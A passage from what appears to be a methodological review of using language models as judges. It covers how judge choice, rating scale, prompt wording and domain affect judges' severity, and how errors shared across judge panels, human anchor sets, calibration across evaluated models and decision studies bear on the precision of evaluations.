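Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of judge is the dominant source of variance in both tasks. In the rating task, this depends on the measure. The table shows how much the bias (the judge's average rating minus the human average) changes when one design choice changes and the others stay the same, in points on the 1 to 7 scale:

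| What changes | Sentiment, average | Toxicity, average | Toxicity, largest | Toxicity, average without the −3 to 3 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.13 |

The choice of judge affects bias more than the rating scale does when the task is sentiment, but the scale has a slightly larger effect when the task is toxicity. In the largest case, changing only the scale shifted a judge's toxicity bias by 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the scale's range. This shift is large compared with the average bias, which was 0.16 points for toxicity and 0.07 for sentiment.

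Most of the scale effect on toxicity comes from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges treat zero as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the scale. A harmless sentence should get −3, which corresponds to 1 on the human scale, but zero corresponds to 4. If a judge made that mistake on one sentence in ten, its average would rise by 0.3 points. Sentiment does have a neutral midpoint, and on that task the −3 to 3 scale did no worse than the 1 to 7 scale.

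The scale's effect also depends on the judge. Excluding the −3 to 3 scale lowers Claude Sonnet 5's average toxicity bias from 0.15 to 0.06 but leaves Qwen 3.8 27B's at 0.23. A team can therefore reduce Sonnet's bias by choosing another scale, but Qwen's requires a correction or a different judge.

The strongest evidence that the judge affects bias more than the scale or prompt is that, on toxicity, changing the judge reversed the direction of bias in 83% of cases, compared with 53% for the scale and 45% for the prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff describe these as shares of pairs of designs, but 83% is too high for that. At most 25 of the 45 possible pairs of judges (56%) can have opposite signs, which happens when five of the ten judges rate too high and five too low. The figure does match 10 of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, so they may have counted a combination whenever any two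 judges differed in direction. If so, the comparison is biased towards finding a larger effect for the judge, because ten judges have many more chances to differ than four scales or three prompts.

The classification task gives better evidence that the judge has a larger effect than the prompt. Changing the judge moved the share of lenient errors by 23.2 points on average, compared with 18.1 for changing the prompt. But on the 124 items where almost all the designs agreed, changing the prompt had the larger effect (43.3 points, compared with 38.4 for the judge).

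The judge model that agreed best with people on toxicity also depended on the prompt and rating scale. Six different models came first across the 12 combinations. GLM-5.3 came first in four and ninth in two others. An evaluator who picks a judge under one prompt and scale should therefore repeat the comparison before changing either.

### Instructions to grade strictly

Changing a few sentences of the prompt can have a much larger effect than any in that study. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) used language models to mark a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken. Two people had marked every exam out of 35, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. The normal prompt told the model to be a "strict but fair" teaching assistant. The altered prompt replaced that sentence with three others, which told it to be harsh, to give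 the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and to "never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly".

This change pushed 14 of 17 open-weight models out of the acceptable range, which Habibullah and colleagues define as an average absolute error below 8 points. Three models gave all or nearly all students a zero. The larger closed models were affected much less. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error, for example, rose only from 1.86 to 2.75 points. Two milder prompts, which asked for rigorous or exacting marking without forbidding partial credit, each pushed only 2 of the 13 open-weight models tested out of the acceptable range.

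To find out which sentences did the damage, Habibullah and colleagues kept the "harsh" opening and crossed the other two. The table gives the average absolute error in points:

| Added to the opening | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Mistral Small 24B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.37 | 5.62 | 8.46 |
| Minimum defensible score | 15.55 | 10.33 | 23.45 |
| No partial credit | 12.92 | 26.04 | 26.04 |
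| Both | 20.26 | 26.03 | 26.04 |

An error of 26 points means that the model gave everyone a zero. The ban on partial credit was enough by itself to stop Mistral and Llama from grading, while the minimum-score rule raised Qwen's error more than the ban did. The tone of the prompt mattered less. With both rules in place, the errors under "strict", "rigorous" and "fair" openings differed by at most 2.15 points in any of the five models tested, and Mistral's error was 25.05 even with the "fair" opening.

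The results differed on a second exam, in machine learning, where the strict prompt increased the error of ten models but reduced that of the other seven. Most models had marked this exam too generously under the normal prompt, so extra severity cancelled part of their error. Models with a more generous starting bias tended to have a more favourable change in error under the strict prompt (a correlation of −0.73). Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because a model with a large starting error has more room to improve.

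Judge, prompt and domain can all interact. When GPT-5.4 was prompted to mark leniently, its error on the vision exam fell from 4.69 to 2.69 points because it had been too severe, but its error on the machine learning exam rose from 4.30 to 8.30. Tuning a prompt on one exam can therefore make grading less accurate on another.

Training can also change a judge's sensitivity to the prompt. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open models on about 3,900 human-marked answers from the two exams. When they tested these models with the three severe prompts on held-out students, the average error rose by at most 0.32 points.

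### The prompt component depends on the prompts

The small effect of wording in Messing's study is compatible with the very large one in the exam study because the two studies varied their prompts in different ways. Messing tested paraphrases of the same instructions, while Habibullah and colleagues changed the marking policy. A variance component for prompts describes variation across the population of prompts that the tested ones represent, so it has no single value for a judge or a benchmark.

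Suppose three paraphrases of a prompt produce average scores of 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1. The variance between these averages is 0.01. If we add a fourth prompt that bans partial credit and produces an average of 4.0, the variance rises to 2.26. We can't tell from this variance alone that the paraphrases hardly differ and that the ban lowers scores by three points.

Messing gives a real example from MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of a judge. Four versions of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and the prompt terms made up 2.7% of the variance of the average. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many responses before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt terms' share of the variance to 70%.

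Messing left out the fifth version because it changed the answer format, so it was not interchangeable with the others. The strict exam prompt and the long classification prompt also go beyond rewording, so they belong in the model as fixed effects, and the analyst should report the size and direction of each effect. Readers need the text of the prompts, because "prompt wording explains 3% of the variance" means little if they don't know how the prompts differed.

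The same caution applies to a result from Hardy and Kim, who compared ratings of lesson transcripts with how much the teachers' students learned. They found that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in error. That figure covers only the prompting strategies they tried, and a badly worded rule could have a larger effect. Because they squared the errors, their percentages also don't show whether a prompt made the ratings too high or too low.

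### Prompt effects and random calls

With few repeats, random variation between calls can look like an effect of wording. A judge that picks between two answers at random will, by chance, favour one answer under some prompts and the other under others. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* measures this problem with a control test in which the prompts treated as different were identical, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls for each combination of prompt and answer order, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041, where zero means that wording has no effect on the chance of each verdict.

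The paper's correction uses how often separate calls with the same prompt agree to estimate the noise, and then subtracts it. In the control test, the corrected estimate was −0.005, close to the true value. In a comparison over 50 items, the correction reversed which of two judges seemed more sensitive to wording:

| Judge | Uncorrected prompt effect | Corrected prompt effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
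| Gemma 3 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

The reversal is clear for these 50 items, but the interval that allows for a different choice of items just includes zero.

Lowering the temperature makes repeated verdicts more consistent, but it can strengthen the effect of wording. When the temperature fell from 1 to 0, the corrected prompt effect for a Qwen judge rose from 0.011 to 0.054, while the uncorrected estimate stayed at 0.055. This is probably because a prompt that makes one answer slightly more likely at a high temperature makes the judge choose it every time at zero. A team that grades at temperature zero should therefore test its wording at that setting.

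A crossed model fitted to numerical scores makes a similar correction when it estimates the variance between templates, but a plain comparison of template averages does not.

### Severity changes with the domain

Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, analysed 3,041 answers from a Spanish university, where computing students had answered 50 open-ended questions. An instructor graded each answer from 0 to 10, and three judges graded it without seeing the instructor's grade:

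| Judge | Mean error | Average absolute error | Correlation with the instructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.55 | 1.39 | 0.813 |
| Qwen Flash | +1.28 | 1.61 | 0.785 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.06 | 1.22 | 0.815 |

All three judges were most accurate on software testing, where their average absolute errors ranged from 1.05 to 1.35 points. Errors were largest on software architecture and on Spring Boot, a framework for building web services. Zhao and colleagues suggest that judges do better when a topic has well-defined right answers and worse when it requires design reasoning. This explanation fits architecture better than it fits Spring Boot.

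The direction of the error changed too. DeepSeek's grades were 1.16 points too low on architecture but 0.32 points too high on Spring Boot. Adding 0.55 points to all its grades would correct its overall average, but architecture grades would still be 0.61 points too low and Spring Boot grades would be 0.87 points too high.

Qwen was also unusually lenient on Spring Boot, with a mean error of +2.27. DeepSeek's mean error was 0.87 points higher on this topic than its overall average, and Qwen's was 0.99 points higher. These shifts are so similar that they look like a main effect of the domain rather than an interaction with the judge. Comparing the judges only with each other would have missed this effect, because the gap between them barely changed, from 1.83 points overall to 1.95 on Spring Boot. But the topic had only five questions, so one or two unusual ones could explain much of the shift.

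The data from Zhu and colleagues allow a comparison between two very different kinds of conversation. The table shows each judge's average score minus the panel's average, as a percentage of the scale's range:

| Judge | MT-Bench (general chat) | MindEval (mental-health support) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +9% | −4% |
| Llama | +6% | +16% |
| Qwen | −3% | +3% |
| Claude | −5% | −10% |
| GPT | −7% | −6% |

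Gemini is the most lenient judge on general chat but stricter than the panel's average on mental-health support. Zhu and colleagues call it one of the harshest judges on MindEval, but its harsh scores went to the weaker models. It scored Qwen's conversations 0.79 points below the panel's average and Llama's 0.40 points below, while it scored Claude's 0.29 points above. The two benchmarks also differ in their rubrics, scales and conversation length, so the subject may not be the only cause of the change.

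Correcting a judge's scores on one benchmark with a severity estimate from another can make them worse. Gemini's 9% leniency on MT-Bench would be about 0.34 points on MindEval's five-point scale. Its MindEval scores are 0.16 points below the panel's average, and subtracting the MT-Bench estimate would leave them 0.51 points below (the figures are rounded).

A team therefore needs to re-estimate each judge's severity in every domain, and after any change to the rubric or scale. When a domain has few answers, its estimate will be noisy, but the `(1 | judge:domain)` term shrinks it toward what the judge's overall severity predicts. For a domain the judge has never graded, the model's estimate rests on the assumption that the judge will behave as it does elsewhere.

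### A hard domain or harsh grading

If every judge gives lower scores in law than in mathematics, the evaluated models may be worse at law, or the judges may all grade law more harshly. The domain term in the crossed model combines these two effects. The judge × domain term can't separate them, because it shows only whether one judge is harsher on law than the others are.

To separate them, the evaluator needs trusted outside scores for a sample of answers in each domain. In this invented example, people and one judge score the same answers:

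| Domain | Judge's average | Human average | Judge minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.5 | 7.3 | +0.2 |
| Law | 6.0 | 6.9 | −0.9 |

The judge's average is 1.5 points lower in law than in mathematics. The human averages differ by only 0.4 points, so weaker answers explain that much of the gap. The other 1.1 points come from the judge, which is slightly lenient in mathematics and strict in law. If the human average in law had been 5.8, the judge would have been equally lenient in both domains, and weaker answers would have explained the whole gap.

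Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, kept difficulty and grading separate in this way for a bioinformatics course. Teaching assistants marked 670 answers to 36 questions, and the researchers used those marks to group the questions by difficulty. The average mark was 0.96 out of 1 for the easiest group and 0.40 for the hard one, so a low mark on a hard question was not in itself evidence of harsh grading. Within each group, they then checked whether six language models and the assistants counted the same rubric criteria as met. The models' accuracy fell as the questions got harder.

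The human scores also have to be comparable across domains. If one person marks all the law answers and another marks all the mathematics, a strict law marker will make the judge look lenient in law. Having both people mark some answers from each domain avoids this. If the subjects are too specialised for that, at least two experts can mark each domain, which shows how much the markers within a domain differ. This doesn't show whether experts in one field are stricter than experts in another, so small differences in a judge's severity between such fields remain uncertain.

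## Checking for errors that all the judges share

If every judge scores every answer too high by the same amount c, the crossed model's variance components do not change:

new overall mean = average of (score + c) = old overall mean + c

new judge effect = (old judge mean + c) − (old overall mean + c) = old judge effect

The constant cancels out of every other effect and every residual in the same way. On the Portuguese essays, for example, Sunkavalli's 12 judges averaged 88 points below the human scores. A crossed model fitted only to the judges' scores would show how far apart the judges were, but not their shared gap from the human scores.

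### A preference shared by the whole panel

A constant shift at least cancels when the same judges compare two models. A shared preference for one model's style does not. Suppose Models X and Y both deserve 7.0, but all three judges add 0.6 points for X's confident tone:

| | Model X | Model Y | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7.9 | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| Judge B | 7.6 | 7.0 | 0.6 |
| Judge C | 7.3 | 6.7 | 0.6 |

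Every judge × model interaction is exactly zero, so the fit attributes the whole 0.6 to X's quality. In general,

estimated lead of X = true lead + the panel's average preference for X over Y

The interaction term captures only how far a judge departs from the judges' average preference. Adding judges with the same preference narrows the confidence interval around the wrong estimate. Comparing each judge with the others, as in the tests for self-preference, doesn't reveal the error either, because the others share it.

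### Evidence that judges share errors

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide how pairs of sentences relate: whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli then correlated the judges' errors and converted the average correlation, ρ, into a number of independent votes:

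effective votes = K/[1 + (K − 1)ρ] = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. They gave a unanimous verdict on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped.

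Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label. By the same formula, ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset.

Stronger judges can share more of their errors than weaker ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together counted as only 1.4 independent votes. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an error correlation of about 0.2 and counted as about 3.5 votes. Using models from different companies made little difference, since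 the error correlation was 0.42 among frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini judges. The correlation between frontier and open-weight judges' errors was only 0.07.

Ignoring this dependence makes results look too certain. Ten judges comparing 100 pairs cast 1,000 votes, but there are still only 100 pairs. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' resampled comparisons, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference, but a test that counted each pair once did not. The item terms in a crossed model prevent this mistake, but they don't remove a shared bias.

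An error correlation can also miss a one-sided error. If ten judges each pass 10% of wrong answers, each on a different random set, their errors are uncorrelated but all ten pass rates are too high. The evaluator therefore also needs the average signed error. Kohli's judges favored "contradiction" when they were wrong. On pairs that all nine got wrong, 51% of the mistakes were choices of that label, although it was correct for only 16.5% of pairs.

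Shared errors also depend on what the judges are grading. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The first three columns below show the average correlations between pairs of raters. The last two are calculated from the first three, assuming that any further judges would resemble the five tested.

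| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Unlimited judges, averaged, and one person | Two people, averaged, and a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

On the first two rubrics, judges agree with one another about as much as people do, but much less with people. Even an unlimited panel of judges would predict a person's scores less well than two other people would. Task quality, which has verifiable requirements, is the exception.

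A fair comparison measures the judge and the human raters against the same kind of reference. An average of three people is less noisy than one person, so a judge's correlation on task quality rises from 0.418 with individual people to 0.519 with the average, above the 0.474 between two people. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this mismatch in their main comparison by holding out one person and comparing both that person and the judge with the average of the other two.

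Length is an obvious candidate for a shared bias. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 responses from 25 models. Three AI judges rated them, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. The judges' average verbosity rating for each model correlated at 0.87 with its average word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings.

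Much of that difference may come from noise in the human ratings, whose reliability for verbosity was only 0.31. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, which raises the human figure to about 0.79. The result shows that AI judges rely heavily on length when they rate verbosity, but it is weaker evidence that people rely on length much less.

Contreras also asked the models to describe their own behaviour. Their self-described responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings and 0.18 with the human ratings. Adjusting for length and formatting didn't remove the correlation with the judges' ratings, so the models may share an idea of helpfulness that people don't. Contreras calls this suggestive because it comes from 25 models and one uncorrected test (p = 0.04).

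### Reliability and correctness

A reliability coefficient estimates how closely a panel's scores would match those of another similar panel. An error that both panels would make therefore counts as part of the signal. If true quality, shared error and judge-specific error are independent, with variances Q, S and E, then for K judges

reliability = (Q + S)/(Q + S + E/K)

correlation with true quality = √[Q/(Q + S + E/K)]

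With Q = 0.5, S = 0.5 and E = 1.0, these are the results:

| Judges | Reliability | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

Reliability approaches 1, but the correlation with true quality can't exceed 0.71.

Low reliability does not prove that a judge is bad. Zhu simulated a judge that got 4.72% of checklist verdicts wrong and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. Internal consistency ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu recommends also computing any reliability coefficient on the correct verdicts, which shows the value a perfect judge would get on the same answers.

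### Adding human scores to the crossed model

To measure a shared error, the evaluator needs an anchor set, a sample of items with trusted outside scores. People score the evaluated models' answers to those items with the same rubric as the judges, and their scores go into the same table. A new column, `ai`, is 1 for a judge's score and 0 for a person's, and `rater` identifies the individual judge or person. Leaving out the template terms, the formula is:

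```
score ~ ai * (evaluated + domain) +
  (1 | rater) + (1 | rater:evaluated) + (1 | rater:domain) +
  (1 | evaluated:domain) + (1 | item) +
  (1 | evaluated:item) + (0 + ai | evaluated:item)
```

The asterisk adds the main effects and the interactions `ai:evaluated` and `ai:domain`. With sum-to-zero coding for model and domain, the `ai` coefficient is the average gap between judges and people. R's default coding would instead give the gap for the first model in the first domain.

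Suppose the judges' average minus the human average is as follows for Models X and Y:

| | Mathematics | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Model Y | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Average | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

The `ai` effect is +0.3, so the panel is lenient overall. The interaction with the evaluated model is +0.3 for X and −0.3 for Y, so the panel overstates X's lead by 0.6. The interaction with domain is +0.2 for mathematics and −0.2 for law. If the panel favoured X only in law, the team would also need an `ai:evaluated:domain` term.

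The last random term in the formula accounts for answers that all the judges misread in the same way. Without it, the same mistake made by ten judges would count as ten pieces of evidence about the gap. At least some answers need scores from two people, because a single human score isn't enough to separate the judges' shared misreading from the human grader's own error.

Anchors should be a random sample of items, with answers from every evaluated model. If people check only the answers on which the judges disagree, they will miss the mistakes that all the judges share.

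Detecting a preference for one model takes more anchor answers than detecting general leniency. Suppose the gap between the panel's score and the human score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 60 anchor answers per model, the 95% interval for the difference between two models' average gaps is about ±0.54 points. Narrowing it to ±0.2 would take about 430 answers per model.

### Errors in the human scores

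Random human error widens these intervals but doesn't bias the average gap. Strict or lenient human raters bias it, and with only two or three raters, the uncertainty about their severity can be larger than the sampling error from the anchor answers.

Having several people rate each answer reduces the random part of their error. Messing's nine coders, who judged which country 50 responses favoured, had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.38, but the reliability of their combined rating was 0.85. The evaluator can also compare a judge's error with the differences between human raters. On one of four English essay sets, the best of Sunkavalli's judges had a typical error of 2.63 points, compared with a difference of 2.74 points between two trained raters. On the other three sets, even the best judge's error was larger than the difference between the raters.

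*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which a rater may consider several ratings reasonable. If the instructions allow only one, people and judges may choose differently even when they would accept the same set. Across 11 rating tasks, judges chosen for their agreement with these forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by a method that records every rating a person considers reasonable.

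People may also share a bias with the judges. If both reward a confident tone, human anchors won't reveal it. A partial remedy is to include items whose correct scores don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as programs the evaluator can run. Zhu's constructed science answers also meet this condition. Five of their 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so a rewrite of the checklist could start there. Constructed answers may not resemble the ones a team actually needs to grade, so the team still needs human anchors as well.

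### Two tests against human scores

Sunkavalli tested how much a small anchor set helps. For each judge, the trial drew anchor essays at random, estimated a correction and applied it to 400 other Portuguese essays, and it repeated this 200 times. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error, averaged over judges) on the 1,000-point scale:

| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error |
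|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average gap | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average gap | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the average gap | 100 | 160 |
| Fit a straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Match percentiles | 100 | 178 |

Thirty anchors give an improvement of 29 points, compared with 31 points for 100 anchors using the same method. Adding more anchors would help little, because subtracting an average does not remove each judge's disagreements about particular essays. Error in the human scores also accounts for part of the remaining 160 points.

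At a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheaper judges, wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Correcting with 100 anchors cut that to 10% but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. It still misclassified 26% of essays, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass/fail decisions alone.

Anchors also need rescoring when the judge changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, which could look like a sudden decline in students' writing. Calibrating each version on 100 anchors reduced the false decline to an average of 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points across calibrations.

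Messing's comparison with the nine coders shows how well averaging works without a human correction. Single combinations of judge, wording and temperature matched the coders' majority 76.3% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised agreement to 80%, and 73% of the single combinations scored lower than that.

The gain of 3.7 percentage points amounts to fewer than two responses out of 50, so it is only weak evidence of an improvement. After averaging, the pipeline still disagreed with the human majority on ten responses. Messing points out that a decision study projects precision rather than accuracy, and that averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges share.

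### How many human labels can a judge save?

An evaluator can combine a few human labels with many cheap AI verdicts. One method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's pass rate on a large set of answers and adds the human pass rate minus the judge's pass rate on a smaller labelled set. This removes the judge's bias, including any part shared with other judges. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) works out how many human labels such methods can save for pass/fail scores.

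How much AI verdicts can reduce the need for human labels depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones on one model's answers. Even with unlimited AI verdicts, n human labels can be worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) human labels used alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the correct verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

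The judge in the earlier example passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, the judge's verdicts are correct 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88% of the time, so the bound applies. The squared correlation is 0.24, and a task that would need 1,000 human labels without the judge needs 759 with it. The reduction is small because the judge makes more mistakes than the model does, so many of the answers it fails are actually right.

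In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Larger gains are possible if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator chooses answers uniformly at random for labeling, so a better sampling plan might increase the gain somewhat.

High agreement alone doesn't remove the need for labels. A judge that agrees with the correct verdicts 95% of the time can still put a model's pass rate 5 points too high or too low. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is certain only if they differ by more than 10 points.

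The error can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge grades answers to yes/no questions by comparing them with its own, which are right 80% of the time. Model X is right 85% of the time and Model Y 95%, and both answer correctly whenever the judge does. X gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 15% of questions, and Y on 5%. Adding the 80% that all three get right gives X a score of 95% and Y a score of 85%.

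### When calibration differs between evaluated models

Because human labels are expensive, a team may want to measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and use them to correct every model's score. The usual correction for pass/fail verdicts is

corrected accuracy = (pass rate − share of wrong answers passed)/(share of right answers passed − share of wrong answers passed)

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing one calibration in this way can bias the comparison between models. In this invented example, Model X writes more persuasive wrong answers than Model Y, so the judge passes more of them:

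| | Model X | Model Y | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 68% | 70% | −2 points |
| Right answers passed | 90% | 90% | |
| Wrong answers passed | 40% | 20% | |
| Raw pass rate | 74% | 69% | +5 points |
| Corrected with Y's error rates | 77.1% | 70% | +7.1 points |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 68% | 70% | −2 points |

With Y's error rates, X's corrected accuracy is (0.74 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 77.1%. X is the worse model, and the correction makes its false lead larger. Wrong answers make up 32% of X's answers, and the judge passes an extra 20% of them, so X's raw pass rate is 6.4 points higher than Y's error rates would predict. The correction divides this excess by 0.70, which gives a bias of 9.1 points. The divisor is smaller, and the bias larger, when the judge is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

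Fiedler found a real reversal with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer, and it passed 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates for Qwen widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Gemma may have reached some of the rejected right answers through faulty reasoning, which the judge had instructions to reject, but the accuracy comparison would still be wrong.

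Calibrating the judge separately for each model didn't fully solve the problem. When the same formula used the judge's error rates for each model, it gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. A version of prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true figure.

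Fiedler recommends reporting, for each model, the share of right answers the judge passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes, along with the difference in this figure between models and an interval for that difference. Sharing a calibration between models can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero and the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Checking whether a calibration can be shared also requires human labels for every model's answers, so sharing saves much less labeling than intended.

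## Correcting the scores and choosing the next design

Once a team has estimated its variance components, it can predict how precise another scoring grid would be before running it. To do this, the team puts the planned numbers of judges, templates, items and repeats into the earlier formulas for averages and differences. This prediction is called a decision study in generalizability theory, and Song and colleagues describe it as the step after estimating the components.

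### Coefficients for rankings and for absolute scores

Analysts often summarize a decision study as a coefficient between 0 and 1. They use the generalizability coefficient when the goal is to rank models and the dependability coefficient when the absolute scores matter, as in a claim that Model X averages 7.0.

generalizability = V(model)/[V(model) + relative error]

dependability = V(model)/[V(model) + absolute error]

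Relative error contains only the effects that can change the gap between two models, such as judge × model. Absolute error also contains effects that move every model together, such as a judge's severity. With K judges, and ignoring noise from items,

relative error = V(judge × model)/K

absolute error = [V(judge) + V(judge × model)]/K

The MT-Bench components estimated earlier were 0.435 for the evaluated model, 0.339 for the judge and 0.326 for their interaction. They give these coefficients:

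| Judges | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

A conventional target is 0.80. To reach it, a team would need three judges if it only wants to rank models like these, and seven if it reports absolute scores.

Neither formula contains the number of questions. As *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out, a single judge's generalizability therefore has a ceiling, which is the value it would reach with unlimited questions. The study estimated this ceiling for four sets of questions, using a generic 0-to-5 rubric. Its nine judges were six current models, a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a copy of one of the six current models, with the copy served through a different provider.

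| Questions | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed for 0.80 | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Chosen to separate models | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |

The columns for judges needed are based on 30 questions and three repeats. Adding three judges can raise the number needed on MT-Bench from 5 to 25, so a reliability coefficient means little unless the team names the judges it covers.

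Changing the grading method can help more than adding judges. On matched MT-Bench data, replacing the generic rubric with the benchmark's own template, 1 to 10 scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3.

Asking judges which of two answers is better raised the ceiling to 0.986, although this test had only 11 systems and four judges. It also introduced a position effect, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, so an evaluator who doesn't balance the order could easily mistake the effect of position for a better system.

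### What the coefficients can hide

Both coefficients depend on which models the team compares, because V(model) is in the numerator. If we keep only Gemini, GPT and Claude as evaluated models in the MT-Bench table, the estimate of V(model) is zero, and so are both coefficients. This happens because the three models are too close for this panel to separate, not because the judges have become worse.

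The minimum detectable difference avoids this problem because it doesn't use V(model). For two models with the same judges, and again ignoring item noise, it is

1.96 × √[2 × V(judge × model)/K]

With the MT-Bench components, the minimum is 1.58 points for one judge and 0.71 for five. The top three models are within 0.14 points of one another. Re-estimating the interaction from those three models alone lowers it to 0.042, which reduces the minimum for five judges to 0.25 points, still above 0.14.

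Many published improvements are also smaller than this kind of threshold. *Ask Which, Not How Good* converted 60 published improvements to a five-point range and found a median of 0.28 points, while the minimum detectable differences for its four question sets were between 0.41 and 1.24 points. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench were smaller than its minimum detectable difference. These minimums come from the generic rubric, and MT-Bench's own rubric would lower its minimum somewhat.

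For pass/fail decisions, a version of the dependability coefficient adds the squared distance between the average score and the pass mark to V(model), in both the numerator and the denominator. With one judge and a pass mark of 7, this coefficient is 0.74 for the MT-Bench data. If every judge became one point more lenient, it would rise to 0.89 because the average would be further from the pass mark, but the judges would wrongly pass more models. Zhu likewise warns that this coefficient doesn't estimate the probability that a pass/fail decision is correct.

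### What extra calls buy

Messing used a decision study to compare 360 possible designs for the safety benchmark. The simplest sends each of the 141 items once to one judge under one prompt.

| Prompts | Judges | Repeats | Calls | Standard error of the safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 141 | Starting point |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1,269 | 49% lower |
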